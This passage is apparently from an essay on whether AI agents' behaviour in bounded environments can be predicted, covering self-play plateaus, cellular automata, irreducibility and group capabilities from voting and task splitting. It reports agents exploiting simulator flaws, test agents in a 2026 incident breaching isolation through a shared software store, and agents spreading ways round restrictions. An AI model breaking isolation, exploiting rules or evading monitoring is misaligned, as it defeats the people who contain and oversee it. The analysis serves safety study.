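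*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which people always lie. A model with four billion parameters could train itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but struggled to progress to six or eight without correct answers from outside. Larger models came closer to the results of training with correct answers, so this limit depends on the model as well as the puzzles. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly describes models that improve, then level off below what outside supervision achieves. Training a model for too long to agree with its own majority answer can make its performance suddenly collapse.

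### Whether the world or the method ran out

When a model stops improving, the cause may be its learning method rather than a limit of its environment. Li, He and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *R-Diverse* using R-Zero, a method in which a Challenger writes mathematics questions and a Solver answers them. The Challenger receives the highest reward when the Solver's most common answer makes up half of its attempts, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. Under R-Zero, the average mathematics score of a four-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

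The Challenger had begun to repeat itself. A judge model classed 71 per cent of its new questions as repeats at first and 84 per cent by the end. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording of questions within the same batch, so the Challenger could bring back old questions or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues call this "diversity illusion". They gave the Challenger a memory of past questions and penalised it for questions with similar solutions, whatever the wording. The score then rose in every round and reached 52.6 in the fifth, while the share of repeats fell from 59 to 53 per cent.

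The starting model and the subject were the same, so much of R-Zero's decline must have come from the method. Five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would continue indefinitely. The loop was also not entirely closed, because a separate model translated the questions into code so that the program could compare their solutions.

The older evidence deserves similar caution. Standish notes that the Tierra run was not especially long, and how far the hide-and-seek agents progressed depended on the computing power used. Baker and colleagues think the sixth stage is final. This is plausible, because the seekers have nothing left to move once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, but the researchers had earlier thought the fourth stage was final.

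### How large a finite space can be

The first premise is true of any environment with fixed rules, but it may have no practical consequences. The rules of Go are short, and the board has only 361 points. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. A position is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches an empty point. A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁵² seconds to examine them all, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The number of possible games grows even faster with board size. A two-by-two board has only 57 legal positions, but these allow 386,356,909,593 different games.

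A large number of possible positions isn't enough to keep a player learning, however. The solitary version of Go allows 2³⁶¹ arrangements of black stones, or about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸, but without an opponent a player soon has nothing left to learn. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect self-play to approach an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Go and chess, self-play does seem to keep producing new ideas. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, rediscovered several patterns that human experts use and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

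*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) applies the same idea to biology. It calls evolution "effectively open-ended" because there are so many possible organisms that we should expect new ones to keep appearing over geological time. This holds even if the number of possible organisms is finite, provided evolution never comes close to producing them all.

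### What agents bring from outside

Of the two conditions in the second premise, the one about reward is less restrictive than it looks. The hide-and-seek environment rewarded agents for hiding and finding, and they learned to use ramps because ramps helped them earn that reward. If "what the environment rewards" includes every skill that indirectly helps an agent get its reward, it includes many that nobody had in mind.

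The other condition, that agents learn only what the space contains, fits the hide-and-seek agents well. They started with random weights, so they learned everything they could do from the game. But a language-model agent has already learned about programming, bargaining and computer security from text before it plays. A game may give it a reason to use this knowledge, but its skills aren't limited to what the game can teach.

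Core War shows how much prior knowledge can matter. Kumar and colleagues say that their search could in principle change programs at random instead of using a language model. But most random changes produce programs that don't work, and they cite earlier research in which a language model's knowledge sped up such searches by orders of magnitude. The rules of Core War allow the same set of programs either way, but a search that uses a language model can reach more of them in a reasonable time.

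This also changes what the stalled self-play experiments mean. If a closed loop can only rework what is in the pretrained weights, as Liu and colleagues argue, then the weights, not the game, set the limit. Chae and colleagues' finding that self-play mainly makes existing solutions more reliable is consistent with this. The limit is real but still leaves room for many capabilities, and nobody has a complete list of what a large model's weights make possible.

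A defender of the argument could reply that the training text is part of the environment. That would defend the second premise but undermine the third. Designers may know a board game thoroughly, but no designer has read all the text used to train a large language model, let alone worked out what a model could do with it.

### What designers miss in their own worlds

Even without pretraining, the third premise is doubtful. Box surfing relied on a feature of the movement rules whose consequences the designers had missed. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run away from the play area carrying boxes as shields, which the penalty for straying was meant to discourage. Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

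Removing an option also does not always remove the ability that depended on it. In the main game, hiders defended themselves against ramps by locking them in place. In a simpler version that Baker and colleagues built, with a single room in one corner, agents could not lock ramps, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them and then blocked the doors. A simpler world can also produce a strategy that a richer one did not, even if it produces fewer overall. In the version with no walls and one agent on each side, only two stages appeared, but some hiders learned to use boxes as movable shields, which is not one of the six stages in the main game.

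Small numerical changes can also matter. In one variant, food kept disappearing and reappearing somewhere in a central square, so the hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples of experience. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, although someone who had seen the first two results might have predicted that a slightly larger square would just take longer.

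Designers can often fix flaws in a simulator when they find them, which is a good reason to experiment there first. But a fix may change less than they hope. In the game where hiders trapped the seekers in a corner, Baker and colleagues tried different penalties for hiders who went too near the walls, and the hiders trapped the seekers in every version. Without a penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away.

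Suarez and colleagues, who modelled their world on commercial online games, remark that players of such games use the designers' decisions to create strategies "far beyond the imagination of the developers". In the same passage, they insist that competition needs a supportive environment. The two claims are compatible because a designer can determine how much room there is for new strategies without knowing which ones will emerge.

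### Finite, foreseeable and safe

The word "bounded" makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it conflates three separate claims. A strategy space is finite if it contains a limited number of strategies. It is foreseeable if someone can predict which strategies the agents will find. It is safe if none of those strategies would cause serious harm.

An environment can have some of these properties without the others. Hide-and-seek was finite and safe, but its designers did not foresee what happened. A control panel with two buttons, one of which opens the floodgates of a dam, is finite and foreseeable but not safe. In Core War, the possible programs are too varied for anyone to survey. Kumar and colleagues point out that the game is Turing-complete, which means that its programs could carry out any computation, given enough memory. The programs are still harmless as long as they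 stay inside the simulator.

Most of the evidence for the argument supports only the first claim. The six stages, the plateaus in artificial life and the stalled language models all suggest that emergence often stops in practice, at least with particular methods and amounts of computing. But researchers found out where it stopped by running the systems, not by predicting it beforehand. Core War programs did tend to converge on similar behaviour, which suggests some predictability, but the tendency was weak.

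There is even less evidence about safety. The hide-and-seek agents did no damage because their world contained nothing valuable, so their behavior is little evidence of what similar learning would do elsewhere. A system that has stopped improving is also not necessarily safe. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues, like Liu and colleagues, that a closed loop cannot add information on its own, but also notes that such training can make a model less safe.

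The argument works better when it is used only to rule out behaviors, not to predict them. A developer who has no idea what a group of agents will do can still be certain that they won't send emails if the agents' computer has no connection to any network. This conclusion is more modest than the original but often more useful. It holds only if the developer is right that the computer has no connection.

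### Agents with the internet, code and money

An agent that can run code, use the internet and spend money has a very different strategy space from a hide-and-seek agent. Its strategies can involve any program it can write and run with the computing power available, any online service that will accept it as a user, and anything people will do for payment. The developers did not build most of this environment, and it changes every day without their knowledge. Physical laws, passwords and budgets still impose limits, but nobody could derive a useful list of strategies from a description such as "whatever is possible on the internet with a thousand pounds".

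Agents can also expand what other agents are able to do. If one agent publishes a program, others can use it to do things they couldn't do before. Leibo and colleagues give a biological precedent. Early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which many later organisms depend on. They created new opportunities for other organisms without any change in the laws of chemistry.

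A rich environment does not guarantee that anything interesting will emerge. Thomas Ray created Tierra, in which the organisms were short programs that evolved by mutation, and he built a version that ran across a network to exploit the complexity of the internet. According to Standish, Ray's team got multicellular organisms to survive mutation without reverting to single cells, but did not achieve the growth in complexity that they wanted. A language-model agent is much better equipped than Tierra's organisms to use what it finds, because it can read a manual, write code and ask for help.

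Developers also have a reason to open the closed loops that provide some of the best evidence for a limit. Liu and colleagues recommend that a model which trains itself look for outside material suited to what it cannot yet do, and create new tasks from it. If this works, the plateaus seen in closed loops will become less relevant to the systems developers build. The recommendation is largely untested, and they call it a major challenge because the model would have to recognise what it doesn't know.

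### Where the limit still holds

The argument still holds for small closed games. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a computer can examine all of them, and self-play cannot produce a strategy that this search would miss. The search would not show what a language model learns from playing the game, but it would include every move the model could make.

It also holds for agents whose tools are narrow enough. Agents that can only look up train times cannot transfer money, however many of them there are. The developer has to check that the tool has no hidden side effects, and that the agents' output doesn't reach a person or another agent with wider powers who might act on it. If both conditions are met, the developer doesn't need to predict what the agents will try.

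Isolation can contain even agents whose behaviour nobody understands, provided that someone has verified that the isolation works. In a 2026 incident, test agents that were supposed to be separate from one another made contact through a shared software store. Checks therefore need to cover storage, passwords and shared services as well as network connections.

Isolation limits what agents can do while they are inside an environment, but they can still use the skills they learned there after they leave, as Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers and the language models in the SPIRAL experiments did. A developer who trains agents in a sealed environment and then releases them can't rely on its limits, because the relevant limits are those of the place where the agents will work.

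## Why knowing the rules does not reveal the behaviour

A developer may know every rule of the world in which agents train, and every line of the training code, and still not know what the agents will learn to do. This claim is half of the second premise of the argument for concern, and box surfing is an example of it. But information theory, the mathematics of how much one can learn from data, seems to rule the claim out. If a program generates all of an agent's experience from a few fixed rules, it is hard to see how the agent could learn anything that wasn't already in the rules.

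### The objection from information theory

Two standard results support the objection. The data processing inequality concerns an unknown W, some data X that carry information about it, and new data Y that someone computes from X alone:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is the information, in bits, that one variable carries about another. Processing can lose information about W but can't create any. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph, but the result contains no more evidence of who was in the room than the original did.

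The other result concerns Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. For any deterministic procedure f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The reason is simple. Anyone who has a program for x and a program for f can run one after the other and print f(x).

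Finzi and colleagues apply Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, the training algorithm is also short, and a deterministic generator with a fixed starting number can supply the random choices in training. A short program can therefore produce all of the finished network's tens of millions of parameters. This means their Kolmogorov complexity is small, so by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing.

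The rules of chess do not reveal everything that AlphaZero's network contains. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained simple statistical models to detect human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. The models detected many of these concepts, often more accurately than from the raw board position, although the network had never seen a human game. Early in training, AlphaZero's judgement of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. Mobility became important later, as did king safety, which the rules do not mention. The method finds correlations, so it can't prove that the network uses these concepts, and the match with human concepts was incomplete.

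### Observers with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues accept both results but point out that the results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess and a perfect chess player are almost the same thing, because a short program can find the best move by examining every possible continuation. That program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so for anyone with a real computer, the rules and the perfect player are very different.

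Pseudorandom generators are the simplest example. A generator stretches a short secret key of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key, so the string contains only k bits of uncertainty for them. But if the generator is secure, no reasonably fast algorithm can tell its output from coin tosses, so an observer with limited computing power faces almost n bits of uncertainty. The deterministic program has created unpredictability for that observer. This assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography relies on it.

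Randomness is not knowledge, however, so Finzi and colleagues separate the two. They set a time limit T and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has the program. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

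- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that the limited observer can extract
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what remains unpredictable to that observer

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since there is nothing to learn about them except that they are random. A repeating pattern has little of either. English text has a lot of structure, but Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity was still only a tiny fraction of its total information.

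### A rule that fits on one line

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell looks at itself and its two neighbours and applies the same rule to find its next value. One can think of the cells as very simple agents that see only the agents beside them. There are 256 possible rules. Rule 30, which Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes in an equivalent form, is:

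new value = left XOR (centre OR right)

"XOR" means that exactly one of the two sides is 1. A cell whose left neighbour is 1 therefore becomes 1 only if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first six steps are:

```
step 0          1
step 1         111
step 2        11001
step 3       1101111
step 4      110010001
step 5     11011110111
step 6    1100100001001
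```

The rows contain 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9 and 5 ones. The next row contains 12, which is easy to check by applying the rule but very hard to guess from the rows above.

Rule 22 looks no harder or easier than rule 30. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells it looks at is 1. But *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz, 2026) proves that row m of rule 22's pattern contains 2ᵇ ones if m is even and three times as many if m is odd, where b is the number of 1s in the binary form of m/2, rounded down. For row 1,000,000, m/2 is 500,000, which has seven 1s in binary, so we know the row contains 2⁷ = 128 ones without computing the rows before it. No comparable formula is known for rule 30, although the two rules differ in only one term when written as algebra.

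Finzi and colleagues measured how much a learner can extract from such systems. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and estimated epiplexity from how the models' errors fell during training. A long, gradual fall means the model is learning a lot of structure. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

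### When simulation costs too much

A learner may have to extract more structure than the rules contain. In the Game of Life, an observer without enough computing power to simulate the grid has to learn about gliders and other patterns instead, and that knowledge takes far more space to write down than the rules do. Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing a weak observer like this one with a stronger one. In an emergent system, both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the weak observer needs more to predict many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger.

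The researchers have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. They ran their experiment on rule 54, which, like the Game of Life, produces moving patterns. Models had to predict a row 64 steps ahead. Some gave the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way, 16 rows in all.

With little computing power, the direct models described the data more compactly than the step-by-step models. As computing power increased, the direct models' epiplexity rose, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to their learning to recognise more patterns and more kinds of collision. Past a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. Models that wrote out only two, four or eight rows never gained an advantage.

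So a learner that lacks the computing power to run the rules may need a more complicated picture of the world than one that has it. This also makes sense of AlphaZero. A player that could search every game to the end would have no use for king safety, but without that ability it has to store some way of judging positions early. Finzi and colleagues expect the sudden simplification to be rare outside such experiments, because the brute-force method is usually infeasible for natural data.

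These models saw only rows of cells, while developers have the source code, which can help them predict behaviour. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse for a learner who receives the simulator's code. But the code helps only a developer who has enough computing power to run it and knows the inputs. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of a 32-cell row and asked models to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The computing power needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the models had to consider every possibility. A developer whose agents will meet strangers' agents on the internet lacks far more than five bits of the input.

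### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through every step. This is close to Bedau's idea of weak emergence, in which simulation is also the only way to find out what the system will do. Wolfram conjectured that most cellular automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible.

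Nobody knows a shortcut for computing the centre column of the rule 30 pattern, but nobody has proved that none exists. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three questions about the column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The questions are whether it ever settles into a repeating cycle, whether 0 and 1 appear equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth value takes at least about n steps of work. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an enthusiasts' page, all three were still open in October 2026. Condrey proved that the column never becomes constant, but nobody has ruled out any longer cycle.

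The evidence is stronger for rule 110, under which a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a method for turning any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row for rule 110. Predicting what the rule does in general is therefore as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program does. *On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation* (2012) makes the same point about the Game of Life. Some questions about the eventual behaviour of such systems have no general method of solution. That result assumes unlimited space and time, though, and real agents run on finite machines for finite periods.

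A recent result bears more closely on testing agents separately. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) built rule 110 out of three simpler rules, assigned to neighbouring cells in a repeating order. If every cell in a row follows the same one of these rules, the row soon freezes or oscillates. In the mixture, Noronha writes each 0 of rule 110 as the block 100 and each 1 as 000, and three steps of the mixture then match one step of rule 110 exactly. Each of the three rules treats left and right neighbours the same way, but rule 110 does not, and this asymmetry comes entirely from how the rules are arranged. From random starting rows, the mixture settled into rule 110's behaviour more than 90 per cent of the time. Someone who had tested each rule on its own would have seen only freezing or oscillation and had no reason to expect a universal computer.

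Irreducibility limits prediction for safe and dangerous systems alike, so it gives no reason to expect the next surprise to be a cyberattack rather than something harmless, such as a new way to move a box. Theorems about one-dimensional cellular automata also don't automatically apply to groups of AI agents. They do show that simple parts and known rules don't guarantee foreseeable behaviour.

### Predictable averages

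The best reply is that people seldom need to predict every detail. A cubic metre of air contains more than 10²⁵ molecules. *Prediction* (2010) explains that each follows a chaotic path that nobody can predict beyond a few collisions. The pressure on the walls is still easy to calculate, because it depends on the average effect of all the collisions. When N contributions vary independently, the random variation in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For a cubic metre of air, this variation is less than one part in a trillion.

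Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for something similar in the 256 elementary automata. They grouped cells into blocks, discarded some detail, and checked whether a simpler rule could predict the blocks. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only when all its cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous step. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate, regardless of the surrounding cells.

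Israeli and Goldenfeld's method worked for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, although they could not say whether a larger search would have succeeded. For rule 110 they found a completely predictable description, but it only records whether a block of five cells reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces that block, so it can appear only at the start. An irreducible system may therefore have predictable features that are not useful to know.

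The starting point can also affect whether an average is predictable. Suppose a rule 30 row begins as independent fair coin tosses. Each new value is the left neighbour's value, flipped or not according to the other two cells, so it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true at every later step. But if the row starts with a single 1, finding the proportion of 1s in the centre column is one of Wolfram's unsolved prize problems.

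Finzi and colleagues found predictable averages in the Lorenz system, three equations that physicists use as a standard example of chaos. They trained a language model to predict the system's state so far ahead that a tiny error in the starting point would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. Knowing the approximate starting point gave the model almost no advantage. It still learned roughly how often the system visits each region, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. But this shape isn't obvious from the equations, and researchers needed extensive simulations to discover it.

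Average performance in machine learning can be just as regular. A formula that Finzi and colleagues use for language models gives the average prediction error L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens (short pieces of text) D:

L = 1.69 + (4.91 × 10⁷/N)^0.339 + (1.49 × 10⁹/D)^0.285

Doubling the training text shrinks the last term by about 18 per cent. A previous run can also be a guide. McGrath and colleagues found that chess concepts developed in a remarkably similar way in a second AlphaZero training run. Other systems may be less consistent, since Bansal and colleagues' sumo wrestlers learned different tricks in different runs.

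### Averages and single events

Some safety questions concern averages of this kind, such as how many tasks a group of agents will complete in a day, what share of its answers will be wrong, and how often its members will refuse a harmful request. A developer can estimate these by measuring a sample, if the sample resembles real use.

Other questions concern events that need to happen only once, such as one agent finding a working exploit, coming across a password or getting a message out of an isolated network. Such an event can be invisible in an average. For example, if a model acquires a skill that cuts its prediction error by 10 units on one token in a million, its average error falls by 0.00001, which nobody would notice in a total of about 2.

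Tests can miss dangerous behaviour too. If a group of agents does something dangerous in one run out of 100,000, a developer who tests 1,000 independent runs has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Once the agents are in use, it will happen about ten times in every million runs. Insurers forecast rare events such as house fires quite well because they have records of many earlier fires, but developers have no such records for a capability that has never appeared.

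The comparison with a gas also fails because agents are often not independent. Copies of one language model may all make the same mistake when they receive the same misleading message, so their errors don't cancel out. An agent that discovers a way around a restriction can also send instructions to all the others and so change the average behaviour, whereas a molecule that takes an unusual path has no lasting effect on the pressure.

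Verified isolation can still rule out some individual events, and rule 30 allows a similar guarantee. Its pattern spreads by exactly one cell per step in each direction, so a cell 1,000 places from the start is certain to remain 0 for the first 999 steps. This follows from the rule alone, however complicated the pattern inside becomes.

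## How a group can do what none of its members can

Individual agents learned box surfing under pressure from their opponents. A group capability can appear without any agent learning anything, because it comes from how the agents' work combines. Whether a group has such a capability depends on the resources of the lone member it is compared with. A member that can't do a job alone might manage it with more tools, more information or a larger context (the limited amount of text it can keep in view).

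### Combining tools and knowledge

The simplest way for a group to gain an ability is to combine abilities that its members hold separately. Hammond and colleagues imagine three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. None of them can design a dangerous compound alone, but they might do so together if someone connects them in a loop, so that each test informs the next plan. Information can be combined in the same way. In an inference attack, people who each have limited access to sensitive records pool what they have seen and work out something that none of them was allowed to know. If many small agents can do this, it is not safe to assume that agents with restricted access are harmless.

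Hammond and colleagues also offer an analogy from reinforcement learning, in which a short-sighted actor and a passive critic can plan ahead together. Suppose turning left earns 1 point now and nothing afterwards, while turning right earns nothing now and 10 points two steps later. The actor considers only its next score, so on its own it turns left. The critic takes no actions, but it has learned to estimate how much reward usually follows from each position. If the critic's estimate counts towards the actor's next score, turning right is worth 10 and turning left is worth 1, so the actor turns right. The pair gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, even though the actor is still short-sighted and the critic still only makes estimates.

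In actor-critic systems, a long-term plan need not be inside any one component. But engineers design these systems to work this way, so the analogy doesn't show that this will happen by accident.

### Dividing the work

Agents with identical skills can also gain from splitting a task, because each has less to keep track of. Language models tend to become less reliable as their context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this loss of reliability against the information lost when one agent hands over to another.

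In one illustrative example, an agent reconciles a ledger, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. The agent has about a 1 per cent chance of error on the first transaction, 5 per cent on the twenty-second and 19 per cent on the hundredth. A fresh agent starts again at about 1 per cent but has only its predecessor's summary to work from, and each handover cuts the chance of overall success by about 2 per cent. Handing over after every transaction therefore beats using a single agent only for ledgers of 22 transactions or more. With 100 transactions, one agent would get everything right about once in 50,000 attempts. A hundred agents with one transaction each would do so about 5 per cent of the time, and twenty agents with five each about 16 per cent, because they make fewer handovers.

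Anchan and Sen then measured both costs for a real model with about 20 billion parameters. They correctly predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

The work has to be divided well. Anchan and Sen discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues using a task in which investors' transactions were buried in long price tables. An expert designed a system with separate agents to extract and calculate each investor's figures, which raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Frameworks that automatically organised the agents gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's design raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because the model could not do even the small steps reliably.

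*PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions from public data, attributes the benefit of specialised agents to better organisation of the work rather than better reasoning. The agents helped about as much with easy questions as with hard ones, and smaller models with specialised agents could outperform larger models without them. But coordinating agents also takes effort. In the Minecraft experiments in *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), that effort rose sharply as teams grew, even though each agent had the same number of actions or fewer.

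The second agent may not always matter. Anchan and Sen point out that when a task has independent branches, one agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context between branches.

### Memory that outlasts an agent

Dividing a long task among agents works only if later agents know what earlier ones found out. Some transactions in Anchan and Sen's ledgers release money that an earlier transaction put on hold, but they give only the hold's reference number, not the amount. A new agent can know the amount only if a predecessor wrote it down, in which case the group has kept information from a transaction the new agent never saw.

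Agents that never run at the same time can still pass information to each other through a shared file or message board. This can give the group a long-term memory even if its members have none. Hammond and colleagues count the lack of such memory among the limitations that make individual systems safer. Shutting down an agent or restarting it with an empty context does not erase what it has left for others.

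But losses in these notes add up. If each handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing something essential, a chain of 1,000 handovers succeeds at most 37 per cent of the time, however good the agents are.

### Searching in parallel

When a group is looking for something, a single success can be enough for everyone. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of finding it, the chance that at least one does is

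1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each agent independently has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent with 20 agents and 92 per cent with 50. The agent that succeeds can then send the answer to the others. The group must also be able to recognise a correct answer, which is easier for a password than for a business plan because a password can be tested immediately. If all the agents try the same approaches, extra ones add little.

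*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) finds the expected pattern in published test results. Groups gained 90 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where agents can follow many leads at once. Single agents did better on SWE-bench, which involves repairing software and requires a shared understanding of the code. Part of the groups' advantage may come only from extra computing, since twenty searchers use about twenty times as much as one.

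### Checking and voting

The extra reliability a group gains from a majority vote can decide whether it completes a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Now let three agents do each step and accept the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents are wrong or all three are:

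3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error per step falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 97 per cent, although none of the agents has become better at the task.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. Anchan and Sen use a simple model of shared errors, in which all the agents give the same answer, right or wrong, with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. If ε is one agent's error rate, then

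error of the vote = ρε + (1 − ρ) × error of an independent vote

For three agents with an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives:

| ρ | Error per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 60% |
| 1 | 1% | 37% |

Adding voters cannot reduce the error below ρε. At ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of voters would complete the task only about 90 per cent of the time. This limit matters in practice because copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

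Agents can also discuss a problem before answering. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that the outcome depended mainly on how well the agents reasoned to begin with and how diverse they were. Mixing different models brought modest but consistent gains when some of them were strong. When all the agents were weak, changing the order or length of the debate made almost no difference.

### A million steps without an error

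Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting and voting to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc cannot go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models of 2025, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs but almost never with many more.

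Meyerson and colleagues used a new agent for every move. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. This passed on everything that mattered, so the handovers lost essentially nothing. For each move, the system collected answers from a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the probability that the right answer wins is

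1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the measured rate. The chance of getting every move right is then about 99.9 per cent if the winning answer must lead by three votes, 35 per cent if it must lead by two, and practically zero without voting. Each extra vote in the required lead allows the system to complete a task about a thousand times longer. The real system required a lead of three and made no mistakes.

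The method would have been impractical with longer assignments, because two agents that each write out hundreds of moves will rarely produce exactly the same correct sequence. The expected amount of computation needed to reach agreement therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The errors were not fully independent either. In a preliminary test on 10,000 positions, no position produced a wrong answer twice, but in the full run some moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were often wrong, removed some of the shared errors.

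This is a group capability by the ordinary definition, but it was expected. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into moves, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. They also measured the error rate of single answers first, calculated how large a lead they needed, and got the result they had predicted. When someone designs the whole arrangement, tests of the parts can predict what the group will do, but this is much less reassuring about agents that interact without a plan.

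Meyerson and colleagues think that dividing work into very small steps could make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one step is easier to monitor and has less opportunity to collude. This is plausible when an agent is harmful but the project is not. If the project itself is harmful, the same division could hide the harm from the agents doing the work, and the limits on each agent would not restrict what the group can do.

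### Why longer tasks favour groups

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the advantage on long tasks into a theorem. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of steps in a row, and its width w, the number of different abilities that each step requires. If an agent exercises each ability correctly with probability q, it completes a step with probability s = qʷ and the whole task with probability sᵈ. In the group, N agents attempt each step independently, and an aggregator picks the right answer with probability r whenever at least one agent has found it. In the form that Anchan and Sen take to be the intended one, the group's chance of success is

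[r(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)]ᵈ

The relative gain is the group's success rate divided by the single agent's, minus 1. If the group is better at each step, this gain grows without limit as depth increases, because even a small advantage compounds. As width increases, the gain approaches a ceiling of (rN)ᵈ − 1.

A group can succeed far more often than a single agent and still fail almost every time. Suppose one agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and three such agents share an aggregator with r = 0.95. Over 100 steps, the group succeeds about 200 times as often as the single agent, but it still fails more than 99 per cent of the time. With a perfect aggregator it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so most of the group's failures come from the aggregator not recognising the right answer.

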